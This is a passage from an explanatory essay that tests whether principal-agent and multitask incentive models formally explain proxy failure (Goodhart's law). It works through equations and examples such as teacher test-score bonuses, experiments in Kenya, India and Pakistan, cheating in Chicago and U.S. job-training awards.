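# Principal-agent and multitask incentive theory as a formal theory of proxy failure

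## What a theory of proxy failure must explain, and what contract theory offers

Proxy failure occurs when rewarding or selecting on a measure causes it to diverge from the goal it stands for. In the usual example, school officials want pupils to learn but cannot observe learning directly, so they reward teachers for test scores. Teachers then teach to the test, and the scores become a poorer guide to what pupils know. Many people call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of it in monetary policy in 1975. The familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

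Management scholars, sociologists, biologists and computer scientists have all described proxy failure under different names. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues, in words rather than equations, that a single mechanism causes all these cases. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to reward people whose work one cannot fully observe, has had equations for distorted effort since 1991. Can those equations formalize the verbal account, and if so, for which of its cases?

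### The account in words

John and colleagues base their account on four terms. A regulator is any entity that appears to have a goal and pursues it by giving feedback to others. The goal is the state of affairs the regulator seeks to bring about. The agents are whatever receives the feedback, and the proxy is an output or property of the agents that the regulator uses in place of the goal.

The American bank Wells Fargo fits these terms. It wanted profit from its retail customers and judged branch managers daily on sales. As the sales goals tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. According to Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the fake accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and also damaged its reputation.

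The definitions do not require intent, though. Some marsupial mothers bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for a place. In 1920 Hartman watched 18 newborn opossums reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat the mother as the regulator, the quality of her offspring as the goal and speed to the teat as the proxy. Marsupial infants have exceptionally strong forearms at birth, and a weaker infant whose growth has gone into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly, without intending to game the test.

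Regulators use proxies because they cannot observe most goals directly or foresee every consequence of what agents do. They also have to choose between options, and consistent choice requires a ranking, which implies a single scale. John and colleagues therefore insist that a proxy is a scalar, a single number, even when it sums up many inputs. One of their reasons is that this lets researchers connect proxy failure to the mathematics of optimization.

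John and colleagues argue that a pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. First, feedback on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and higher stakes increase the pressure. Second, the system must be complex enough to contain many causal paths to the proxy that partly bypass the goal. At Wells Fargo, where sales were the proxy and profit was the goal, selling a customer a useful credit line raised both. Opening a fake account raised only sales, while patient service that led to no sale served only the goal. Rewarding sales encourages useful credit lines, but it also draws effort into fake accounts and perhaps away from patient service. John and colleagues suspect that more complex systems contain more of these shortcuts, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the idea.

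A formal theory of proxy failure has to explain why some proxies keep working under pressure as well as why others fail. School grades can inflate and still rank pupils. Some biological signals are so tightly linked causally to the quality they indicate that no animal can fake them. A firm whose internal measures drift too far from profit risks bankruptcy, which gives its managers a reason to correct them.

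A theory must also distinguish two kinds of proxy failure. In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues call the failure open when the measure was poor from the start, and closed when the measure gets worse because agents or selection optimize it. Counting a university's public appearances, for example, is an open failure if the count is a bad gauge of the university's effect on society even when no one chases it. The distinction matters for policy because relying more on the proxy may help when the failure is open but tends to make matters worse when it is closed. The classification can also depend on the goal. Psychologists who use a poorly validated test score are suffering open failure if the goal is to understand a mental trait. If the goal is to communicate valid findings, and competition for journal space favours whatever score is easiest to report, the same practice looks closed.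 To settle such cases, a model must specify how well the measure tracked the goal before anyone rewarded it, and how that changes as the reward grows.

John and colleagues summarize a recurring result of the economic models, that the more a measure can be distorted, the weaker the reward tied to it should be. They nevertheless conclude that formal theories of proxy failure are "highly domain specific", and that it is unclear how these theories relate to one another or what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like.

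Most formal work in economics and ecology solves for equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing behaviour, given what the others do. At equilibrium, any divergence between proxy and goal has already reached its final level. John and colleagues also question this approach, because they suspect that much of the interesting behaviour happens before equilibrium is reached. For example, a new trick inside a company may be visible only because the market has not yet had time to punish it.

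In the commentary *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) argues that John and colleagues' account is not fully general, and proposes instead to treat proxy failure as a feature of all systems that adjust themselves towards a target. John and colleagues welcomed the programme but replied that a controller's target state is itself a goal.

### Principals, agents and contracts

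Contract theory starts from a smaller problem, in which a principal wants something done and an agent must exert effort to do it. The principal cannot see what the agent does, only a performance measure that the agent's actions affect. Economists call this moral hazard or hidden action. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2016) illustrates it with car insurance. A driver whose insurer covers every loss has less reason to be careful, and a deductible restores some of that reason by making him pay part of the damage.

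Hidden type, or adverse selection, is a different problem, in which the insurer cannot tell careful drivers from reckless ones when it sells the policy. *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (Georgiadis 2022), a survey of the field, describes models that combine adverse selection with moral hazard. In these models, the agent's cost of effort depends on a trait that only he knows, and the principal offers a menu of contracts from which each type of agent picks the one designed for it.

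In the basic model of hidden action, the agent chooses an effort *e* that the principal cannot see. Effort produces a result *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is noise, such as market conditions or measurement error. The principal sees *x* and pays a fixed wage plus *b* times *x*, where *b* is the incentive strength. Effort costs the agent *c*(*e*), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

Because the agent can refuse the job, the contract must leave him at least as well off as his best alternative would, a requirement economists call the participation constraint. The principal must therefore compensate him for whatever makes the job unattractive, including risk. Pay that depends on *x* depends partly on luck, so an agent who dislikes risk will want extra pay for accepting it. Raising *b* increases the agent's effort but also exposes him to more risk.

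The agent works up to the point where a little more effort would cost him exactly *b*. Knowing this, the principal picks the *b* that makes the two parties' combined gain as large as possible:

*b* = 1 / (1 + *rσ*²*c*″)

Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the noise, and *c*″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. If the agent does not mind risk, *b* is 1 and effort reaches the first-best, the level the principal would obtain if she could reward the goal itself. Otherwise *b* is between 0 and 1.

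A numerical example shows how much risk can matter. Suppose the cost of effort is *e*²/2, so that *c*″ is 1, and *rσ*² is also 1. The best incentive strength is then one half, and the parties' combined gain is 1/4, compared with 1/2 at the first-best. If the principal sets *b* to 1 instead, the agent works as hard as at the first-best, but compensating him for the risk uses up the whole gain.

This model contains no proxy failure, however strong the reward. The result *x* is the principal's own payoff, blurred by noise, and the agent can raise it on average only by doing the work, so no causal path to the measure bypasses the goal. Noise makes a measure expensive to reward, but the model needs something else to make it misleading.

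In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", a collection of cases in which organizations rewarded the wrong thing. Holmström admires the article but finds it thin on alternatives. In 1979 he and Shavell each showed that adding a measure to a contract has value exactly when it carries additional information about what the agent did. That result didn't explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even where they could measure output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by giving the agent several tasks that compete for his attention and allowing the principal's benefit to go unmeasured. Paying for what is easy to measure can then pull effort away from what is not, and the best contract may be a fixed wage. George Baker, in papers of 1992 and 2002, concentrated on measures that respond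 to the agent's actions in different proportions from the goal, so that even a risk-neutral agent misdirects his effort. Holmström thinks economics has since gone beyond Kerr's criticism, because it also studies what firms can use in place of bonuses, such as job design and rules.

### Has economics already formalized Goodhart's law?

One could argue from these models that contract theory already supplies the mathematics of proxy failure. This strong claim is a reconstruction from the models and should not be attributed to any economist, since nobody seems to have asserted it outright.

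Several authors come close to treating principal-agent theory as a formal theory of proxy failure. John and colleagues list it among the literatures that seemed to address proxy failure specifically. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) presents a principal-agent model of scored reporting, with an exact formula for how behaviour shifts once the measure is known. The paper offers this as one quantitative instance of Goodhart's law, not as a formalization of the law. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum post written with Tom Davidson, credits economists with "a sophisticated understanding of the agency problem" but does not mention Goodhart in that remark.

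Others leave contract theory out of the history of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, write that people came to believe in the law before anyone had formalized it, and that attempts to formalize it are recent. Either they overlook the contract theory models of the 1990s or they regard them as models of something else.

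Majka and El-Mhamdi's own approach is statistical and builds on El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and examine how the correlation between measure and goal changes as the measure rises. The result depends on the tails of the discrepancy, meaning how common extreme values are. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, the highest scorer in a very large pool probably owes its score to one of them, and searching a still larger pool does little for the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They assumed that goal and discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and find that the nature of the effect stays the same as long as extreme values of both are rare.

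This is a rival to contract theory. It needs no contract and no agent who weighs pay against effort, so it is a natural candidate for explaining proxy failures driven by selection. It does not address how strongly a regulator should reward a measure the regulator knows to be flawed.

### What would count as success

A resemblance between a case and a model is cheap, and three standards help to tell it from an explanation.

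The case has to fit the model. We must be able to identify something in the world that corresponds to each part of the model, including less obvious parts such as the agent's cost and his option to refuse, without stretching the terms until they mean nothing.

The model also has to derive the divergence between measure and goal. A modeller who simply assumes that their correlation falls as the reward rises has restated Goodhart's law in symbols. The fall should follow from assumptions about what agents can do and how burdensome they find it.

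Finally, the model has to yield a prediction that could turn out false in that domain. The best-known result, that rewards should be weaker when measures are more distorted, is primarily advice to principals, and it becomes a prediction only if we assume that principals follow it. John and colleagues observe that economists tend to treat a practice's existence in real firms as evidence that it is optimal, since the market eliminates bad practices. If we reason that way about every pay scheme, no scheme we observe can count as evidence against the theory.

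The models' results follow from five assumptions that are reasonable for a sales force, though each is doubtful in some other setting.

1. Someone chooses the reward. The principal sets *b* with the agent's response in view, and a bank that dislikes the response can lower it. An opossum cannot decide that the race to the teat should count for less. Natural selection may change how her descendants screen their young, but it does not look ahead.

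2. The agent chooses costly actions. John and colleagues allow agents that are not active in any sense, and a newborn does not weigh forearms against other organs. Selection among many variants sometimes arrives where a calculating agent would have arrived, and the equations may then survive with "cost" reread as growth forgone. Whether they do needs checking case by case.

3. Someone can list the possible actions. The principal in the basic model knows the agent's preferences and the odds of every result at every level of effort. Real regulators meet tricks that they never imagined, as when colonial officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails and residents began to farm rats. Contract theory has a partial answer. Georgiadis reports Carroll's result of 2015 that a principal who knows only some of the agent's options can secure the best guaranteed payoff with a contract linear in output. That protects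 the principal against unknown tricks, but it does not describe how a measure decays as agents discover them.

4. The goal does not depend on the proxy. The models fix what the principal values before anyone acts. In life a proxy can become a goal in its own right: people who first wanted money for what it buys may end up wanting money. The gap between measure and goal then closes, although nobody has behaved any better. For the same reason the goal needs stating before one looks for failure, since John and colleagues concede that one can always find some goal by which a system succeeds.

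5. The system settles. In equilibrium nobody fools the principal. She knows what her contract will lead the agent to do before any output arrives, and gaming is a cost that she has already allowed for. Wells Fargo does not look like that. The goals tightened, the fake accounts multiplied, and only after the discovery did thousands of employees and then the chief executive lose their jobs or resign. Perhaps the bank had struck a balance and misjudged the price, or perhaps there was never a balance to strike. A model of a single contract and a single choice of effort cannot distinguish the two. Contract theorists do have models that run over many periods, but in the standard ones both sides know from the start what the agent is able to do.

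## Teachers paid by test scores: the multitask model worked through

The basic model of hidden action begins to produce proxy failure once the agent can divide his effort between two tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom used a dispute over American schools to introduce the second task. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected the teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized exams cover, and thought a fixed wage would do less harm. The supporters treated teaching as a single activity that a bonus would increase, while the opponents saw it as several activities and thought a bonus would also change how teachers divided their effort among them.

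### A teacher with two tasks

Suppose a teacher can drill pupils for the test or teach them to understand the subject. Let *a*₁ be his effort on drilling and *a*₂ his effort on understanding. The school board wants learning, *y*, but sees only test scores, *p*:

*y* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ + *ε*

*p* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂ + *φ*

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are how much a unit of each effort adds to learning, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are how much it adds to scores, and *ε* and *φ* are luck. The board pays a salary *s* plus *b* times *p*. Effort costs the teacher ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), so each task gets steadily more tiring as the teacher does more of it, but doing more of one does not make the other harder. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons 2001) works through this version, and *Formal Measures in Informal Management* (Gibbons and Kaplan 2015) traces it to a 1994 paper by Feltham and Xie.

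Assume for now that the teacher does not mind risk. An extra unit of drilling earns him *bg*₁ on average and costs him *a*₁, so he adds drilling until *a*₁ = *bg*₁. The same reasoning gives *a*₂ = *bg*₂. Writing each pair of numbers as a vector,

*a* = *b g*

The teacher's choice of effort does not depend on *f*, the effects on learning. He divides his effort among tasks in proportion to how much each raises the test score, regardless of what the pupils need. The board can raise *b* to get more effort on every task the test measures, or lower it to get less, but no value of *b* changes the mix.

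Wages only move money from one party to the other, so the combined gain, or surplus, is expected learning minus the cost of effort. With *a* = *b g* it equals

*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|²

where *f*·*g* is *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, and |*g*|² is *g*₁² + *g*₂², the squared length of *g*. The first term grows in proportion to the bonus and the second with its square. When *f*·*g* is positive, the surplus therefore rises, peaks and falls, and the peak is at

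*b** = *f*·*g* / |*g*|²

If the board could reward learning itself, the teacher would choose *a* = *f* and the surplus would be ½|*f*|², the first-best. The best bonus on scores yields (*f*·*g*)² / 2|*g*|². Dividing the second by the first leaves

(*f*·*g*)² / (|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos²*θ*

where *θ* is the angle between *f* and *g* drawn as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the board loses nothing by paying on scores. If they are at right angles, paying on scores gains it nothing.

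Now suppose both kinds of teaching add equally to learning but the test measures only drilling, so that *f* = (1, 1) and *g* = (1, 0). The angle between *f* and *g* is 45 degrees, the best bonus is 1, and the surplus is half the first-best.

| Bonus *b* | Drilling | Understanding | Learning | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
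| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First-best | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At a bonus of 2, pupils learn as much as they would at the first-best, but the teacher achieves this by only drilling, at twice the cost. The board has to compensate him for that cost or he will leave, and doing so uses up the whole surplus.

The learning column never falls, because expected learning is *b*(*f*·*g*), which rises with the bonus whenever *f*·*g* is positive. In this version of the model, an excessive bonus raises the cost of learning but doesn't reduce the amount. It does reduce the learning that accompanies a given score. A teacher who balanced the two tasks and produced a score of 1 would also have produced 2 units of learning, whereas a score of 1 under the bonus comes with only 1. This divergence between measure and goal is derived from the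 teacher's choices, but it is milder than the one the opponents feared, in which pupils would end up knowing less.

### Distortion as an angle

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterizes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. The angle *θ* is the usual gauge of distortion, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, who adopt it from Baker, also give the best bonus for an agent who dislikes risk:

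*b** = *f*·*g* / (|*g*|² + *rσ*²)

As before, *r* is the agent's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the measure. In the example above, setting *rσ*² to 1 cuts the best bonus from 1 to one half and the surplus from one half to one quarter. Distortion alone had already halved the surplus from its first-best level of 1.

The same angle can describe different faults. With *f* = (1, 1) and *g* = (1, 0), the test doesn't measure something valuable, so the teacher neglects it. With *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1), the test measures everything valuable but also responds to a trick that teaches nothing, such as coaching pupils in how to guess, and the teacher wastes half of his effort on the trick. In both cases the angle is 45 degrees and the board gets half of the first-best. To improve the test, the board would need to know which fault the test has.

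The lengths of the arrows matter less. If examiners multiply every mark by ten, *g* becomes ten times longer, but if the teacher is risk-neutral, the board can undo the change by paying a tenth as much per mark. Gibbons calls this scaling and distinguishes it from alignment, which no change in the bonus can improve.

Correlation is a poor guide to alignment. In Gibbons's example, a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings will neglect the long-run investments that only the stock price reflects. Similarly, a strong intake of pupils raises both learning and scores, so the two can correlate well across classrooms even if teachers' actions affect them quite differently. The correlation a board observes before it ties pay to scores partly reflects factors teachers don't control, which is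 one reason it may not last.

The angle also depends on how tiring each task is for the teacher. The formula above treats drilling and teaching for understanding as equally tiring. If drilling is only a quarter as tiring, a bonus on the same test achieves 80% of the first-best instead of half, because drilling is then most of the work the board would want from teachers anyway. Calculating the distortion of a real exam therefore requires knowing how tiring each teaching method is as well as what effects it has, and how tiring it is is hard to observe.

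### Competing hours

Gibbons notes that his cost function excludes the case in which tasks compete for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom build their main results on that case. Their agent divides his attention among tasks, and his cost depends only on the total. They also drop the usual assumption that people do nothing without a reward. Their agent likes to work up to some limit and needs an incentive only to go beyond it.

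Suppose a teacher on a fixed wage willingly works ten hours and does not mind how he splits them between drilling and teaching for understanding. Suppose also that pupils need both, so the value of his work equals the smaller of the two amounts of time. The board asks for five hours of each and gets a value of 5. It then adds a bonus for drilling. Because the bonus pays him only for drilling, he moves all ten hours to it, and the value falls to 0. A smaller bonus would have the same effect, since any bonus makes drilling the better use of every hour for him, so the best contract is the fixed wage.

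The original theorem is about a contractor who remodels a house. He can attend to things the homeowner cannot measure, such as courtesy and care over details, or to things she can, such as finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless to her if he gives no attention to the unmeasured part, and that his pay is a fixed sum plus a multiple of the measure. They prove that the best multiple is zero, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

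The proof compares three contracts. Under a fixed wage, the contractor works up to his limit and splits his time as the homeowner asks, so she gets something of value. Under any positive bonus, he drops the unmeasured part and the job becomes worthless. Under a negative bonus, he drops the measured part, and she does no better than if she had requested that split under a fixed wage.

The result relies on strong assumptions. The contractor must be indifferent between the two uses of his time, the unmeasured part must be indispensable, and he must be willing to work without a bonus. If he cares even slightly about doing a good job, a very small bonus need not move all his hours to the measured part.

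Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a smoother version, in which the tasks compete only partly. For a risk-neutral teacher who would teach some understanding without a bonus, the best bonus on drilling is

*b** = *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more drilling and a little more teaching for understanding. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, from the teacher's cost function, is the amount of teaching for understanding that each extra unit of drilling displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of the other, the best bonus is one half. If understanding is worth 3 and drilling is still worth 1, the formula gives minus one half, so the board would like to penalize high scores. If teachers can lower scores without effort, the board can't do this, so it pays no bonus. If drilling makes it easier to teach for understanding,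 the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than the value of drilling alone. The opponents of test-based pay were thus making a quantitative claim that experiments can test.

A principal who cannot measure everything can change how tasks are divided as well as weaken the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that she should group the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. One teacher could then cover basic skills for a large bonus while a colleague teaches higher-order thinking for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to American fast-food chains, which own about 30% of their stores and franchise the rest. A franchisee keeps at least 90% of extra sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned store typically gets no explicit incentive. They argue that the franchisee has a reason to look after the business because he owns its long-term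 value, whereas a manager with a large sales bonus would let it run down.

Another remedy is to select agents by their preferences. Chaigneau (2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers who are biased towards whatever it measures badly. It can then strongly reward what it measures well and rely on the managers' own preferences for the rest. In a school, this would mean looking for teachers who care about students' understanding before offering them a bonus for test scores.

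A fixed wage may not remove the incentive to teach to the test, either. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that administrators may take good scores as a sign that a teacher is talented, and later give that teacher a raise or better classes. A board that sets *b* to zero gives up its own control over the incentive, but some incentive remains outside the contract as long as people see the scores and act on them.

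### Harmful actions

Even when hours are not scarce, a bonus can also lower the goal if some action raises the measure and harms the goal. In Hanoi, colonial officials paid for rat tails, and residents began to farm rats. The two tasks are hunting and farming, and the goal is the number of rats removed from the city. Suppose a unit of hunting removes one rat and yields one tail, while a unit of farming adds one live rat to the city and yields two tails. Then *f* = (1, −1) and *g* = (1, 2). These numbers are invented, but the story requires farming to have a negative effect on the goal.

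At a bounty of 1, residents supply one unit of hunting and two of farming. Officials receive five tails, so the policy looks like a success by that measure, but the city has one more rat than before. The arrows are now about 108 degrees apart, and the formula gives a best bounty of −1/5, which means charging residents for every tail they bring in. Residents would respond by bringing in no tails, so the best officials can do is offer no bounty.

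Doubling the bounty would double both the tails and the extra rats. In this linear model, a reward does harm either at every strength or at none, so a bounty cannot work at first and then backfire. Adding a start-up cost makes that possible. Suppose farming also requires a cage that costs half a unit. While the bounty is low, the cage isn't worth buying, so residents only hunt, and a higher bounty means fewer rats. The profit from farming, before paying for the cage, is 2*b*², which covers the cage once the bounty reaches one half. At that point the city goes from having half a rat fewer than it started with to having half a rat more. This is a strong form of closed proxy failure, since the measure works until the reward is large enough to make gaming worthwhile.

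American firms have had similar trouble. Gibbons recounts that Sears paid mechanics in its auto-repair shops based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics talked customers into repairs they didn't need, and California officials prepared to close Sears's auto-repair business statewide. Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model can also cover manipulation of the measure, for example when a manager doctors accounting figures. They add in a footnote that the cost of manipulation can be chosen so that the best bonus is the same as in a model with noise and no manipulation. A weak bonus in a real contract therefore doesn't show whether the principal was worried about gaming or about luck. Researchers who want to test the theory have to look at what agents do.

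### What teachers did

In 1998 a Dutch organization, International Child Support, offered prizes to teachers in 50 Kenyan primary schools, chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered in particular need of help. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) evaluated the program over its two years and the year after. Prizes ranged from bed linen worth about $26 to a suit worth about $51, or 21 to 43% of a typical month's salary. They depended on a school's average score in the district exams for grades 4 to 8.

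The organizers wanted to discourage schools from pushing out weak pupils, so their formula gave very low scores to anyone who missed the exam. An absent pupil got zero for the English essay and 15 out of 100 on each multiple-choice paper, where guessing would probably have earned 25. This prevented one form of gaming, but it also let a school raise its score just by getting more of its enrolled pupils to sit the exam.

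By the second year, the program schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula. Glewwe and colleagues calculate that about two-thirds of the gain came from a seven-percentage-point rise in exam attendance and the rest from higher marks. Attendance at the exam rose even though no fewer pupils dropped out of school. The estimated gain was close to zero on a separate exam that carried no prizes and used mostly fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers were absent about a fifth of the time both before and during the program. They set no more homework, but headmasters reported more test-preparation sessions. The advantage on the formula disappeared after the prizes ended.

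This is close to what *a* = *b g* predicts. Teachers put effort into activities that raised the formula score, including one with no direct effect on learning. But none of the broader outcomes got measurably worse. Glewwe and colleagues point out that a loss might have appeared if narrow and broad teaching had been substitutes. The Kenyan results therefore fit the version of the model without competition between tasks better than the one in which a bonus drives out valuable work. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in broader learning, and the difference between the two exams is not statistically significant.

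The model fits the timing less well, because it assumes the teacher knows *g* from the beginning. The effect on the formula score was 0.13 standard deviations in the first year and grew as teachers worked out the rules. Some apparently did not realize until the first award ceremony that absentees counted against them.

Cheating is an extreme case of a task that raises scores without adding to learning. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for it in the Chicago public schools, using pupils' answers to every question on a standardized test in grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000. They searched for classrooms where scores jumped one year and rose little or fell the next, and where the answers followed suspicious patterns, such as many pupils giving the same unlikely string of answers. They estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms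 each year.

The city later let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions in spring 2002, a few weeks after the official exam. Classrooms suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, their gain shrank to 12.6. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points on the official exam and 21.1 on the retest.

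Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils in certain grades who missed minimum scores. Jacob and Levitt found that, in a classroom one standard deviation below average, probation raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65. The average rate was 1.1% under their strictest definition. They found no significant change in classrooms one standard deviation above average. This makes sense if *b* is the reward for one more point, because an extra point matters a great deal near a cutoff but hardly at all far above it. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where a cheating teacher would have to handle two different exams. These findings directly support the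 model's account of gaming, because cheating varied with both its reward and its difficulty, but they do not show that pupils learned less as a result.

### Large gains with little distortion

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an apparent counterexample, an experiment in 300 rural government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 100 schools earned individual bonuses for their pupils' gains in mathematics and language, teachers in another 100 earned bonuses for the whole school's gains, and the remaining schools served as a comparison. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead of those in the comparison schools in mathematics and 0.17 ahead in language.

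Pupils did better on conceptual questions as well as rote ones, and also in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. The experimenters found no gaming. Teachers did not come to school more often, but they taught more when they were there. The bonuses raised test scores by 0.22 standard deviations. Extra teachers or grants for materials raised them by only 0.09 and cost more.

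Muralidharan and Sundararaman explain this with the same equations. They call the two tasks good teaching practice and test practice. They suggest that in India the two may have similar effects on learning, partly because the whole school system revolves around exams. Frequent testing may also help pupils retain material that is not on the test. The arrows *f* and *g* would then point in nearly the same direction.

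An invented example shows how much the angle matters. Suppose a unit of good practice adds 1 to learning and 0.8 to scores, while a unit of test practice adds 0.8 to learning and 1 to scores. The angle is about 13 degrees, and the best bonus achieves 95% of the first-best. If both 0.8s are changed to 0.2, the angle is about 67 degrees and the best bonus achieves 15%. Teachers respond only to scores in both cases, but in the first case this also serves the pupils well.

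Muralidharan and Sundararaman's second explanation is that when teachers put in little effort without a bonus, there is less good teaching for a bonus to displace. In India, a quarter of teachers were absent on a given day, and fewer than half were actively teaching. In such settings, the gain from extra effort is more likely to outweigh any loss from a worse mix of tasks.

That explanation cannot account for the difference between India and Kenya, because absence was nearly as high in Kenya. The size of the rewards cannot account for it either, since 3% of a year's salary is a little over a third of a month's, which is within the range of the Kenyan prizes. The Kenyan prizes did go to whole schools, and in India individual bonuses raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for group bonuses. This may explain why the Indian gains were larger, but it does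 not obviously explain why they spread to other subjects. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that scores on the unfamiliar questions and unrewarded subjects in India may also partly reflect test-taking skills. Otherwise, the most likely explanation within the model is that the angle was smaller in India, but nobody measured it in either country.

This weakens the model as an explanation. If researchers infer the angle from the outcome, they can attribute a narrow gain to a distorted measure and a broad gain to an undistorted one, so neither result can count against the theory. A bonus that has no effect is harder to explain, because *a* = *b g* implies some response whenever teachers know how to raise scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman report that two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, found no effect on learning.

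A later trial in Pakistan comes closer to testing the mechanism. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) compared pay based on test scores, pay based on a manager's evaluation, and pay with no incentive in 230 schools. Both kinds of incentive raised test scores by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Pay based on scores reduced pupils' love of learning, while pay based on managers' evaluations slightly increased it.

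The teachers' behaviour differed too. Those evaluated by managers came to school more often, while the quality of teaching fell among those paid by scores. Unlike in Kenya, rewarding scores made something valuable worse, as the opponents of test-based pay described by Holmstrom and Milgrom had expected. Andrabi and Brown interpret the results with a multitask model. They use variation within each type of contract to isolate the effects of noise and distortion, and find that the two explain most of the differences. This is stronger evidence for the model than a comparison between countries, because distortion varied among teachers in the same experiment.

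The trial also suggests that a school has options other than a distorted bonus and no bonus. Managers can notice things that an exam misses, even if they could never prove them in court. Gibbons describes how the manufacturer Lincoln Electric pays workers for each piece they produce, but about half of their pay is a bonus that depends on a supervisor's opinion of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. Because no court can enforce a bonus based on opinion, workers have to trust the firm to pay it when they have earned it. The firm has a reason to do so only while its reputation is worth more to it than the money it would save by not paying.

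## Job-training centres in the United States: how a measure degrades once it is rewarded

Muralidharan and Sundararaman could only infer that Indian exams were well aligned with learning, because nobody had measured the distortion separately. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, two economists who studied a federal job-training program in the United States, had more evidence. They could use the program's written award rules, a randomized experiment that estimated what the training achieved, and the changes officials made to the measures over time.

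### What earned an award

In 1982 Congress passed the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), under which more than 620 local centres trained poor people for work. The centres had wide discretion over whom they admitted and how they trained them. Congress wanted the centres to maximize the "return on investment in human capital". For a single trainee, this return is her future earnings minus what she would have earned without the training, minus the cost of providing it.

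Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training. Researchers can estimate it by turning away some applicants at random. The National JTPA Study did this at 16 centres, but it took seven years and by one estimate cost more than $21 million. Courty and Marschke (2003) explain in *Making Government Accountable* that the Department of Labor settled for measures it could collect quickly. The most important was the employment rate at termination, which is the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre formally closed their case. If a centre closed 200 cases in a year and 130 of those trainees had a job when their cases closed, its rate was 65%.

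This rate counts jobs whether or not the training led to them. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees, between a quarter and a third already had a job when they started, and many of those still had the same job at the end. Critics expected centres to admit people who would find work anyway, a practice known as cream skimming. Some studies found that managers preferred such applicants, but this shows a distortion only if those applicants also gained less from training than the people the centres turned away.

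*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes how 16 states converted the measures into awards between 1987 and 1989. The awards were added to centres' budgets. Nationally, they averaged about $120,000, or 7% of a centre's budget, and the largest was 57% of the budget. Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training and could use the rest for staff pay, though few seem to have done so. Managers also had reason to want awards because a bigger budget let them serve more clients and a good score helped their reputations. Mayors cited awards as evidence of their success against poverty. The incentive strength *b* was therefore real, but nobody knows how much the awards mattered to the people making the decisions.

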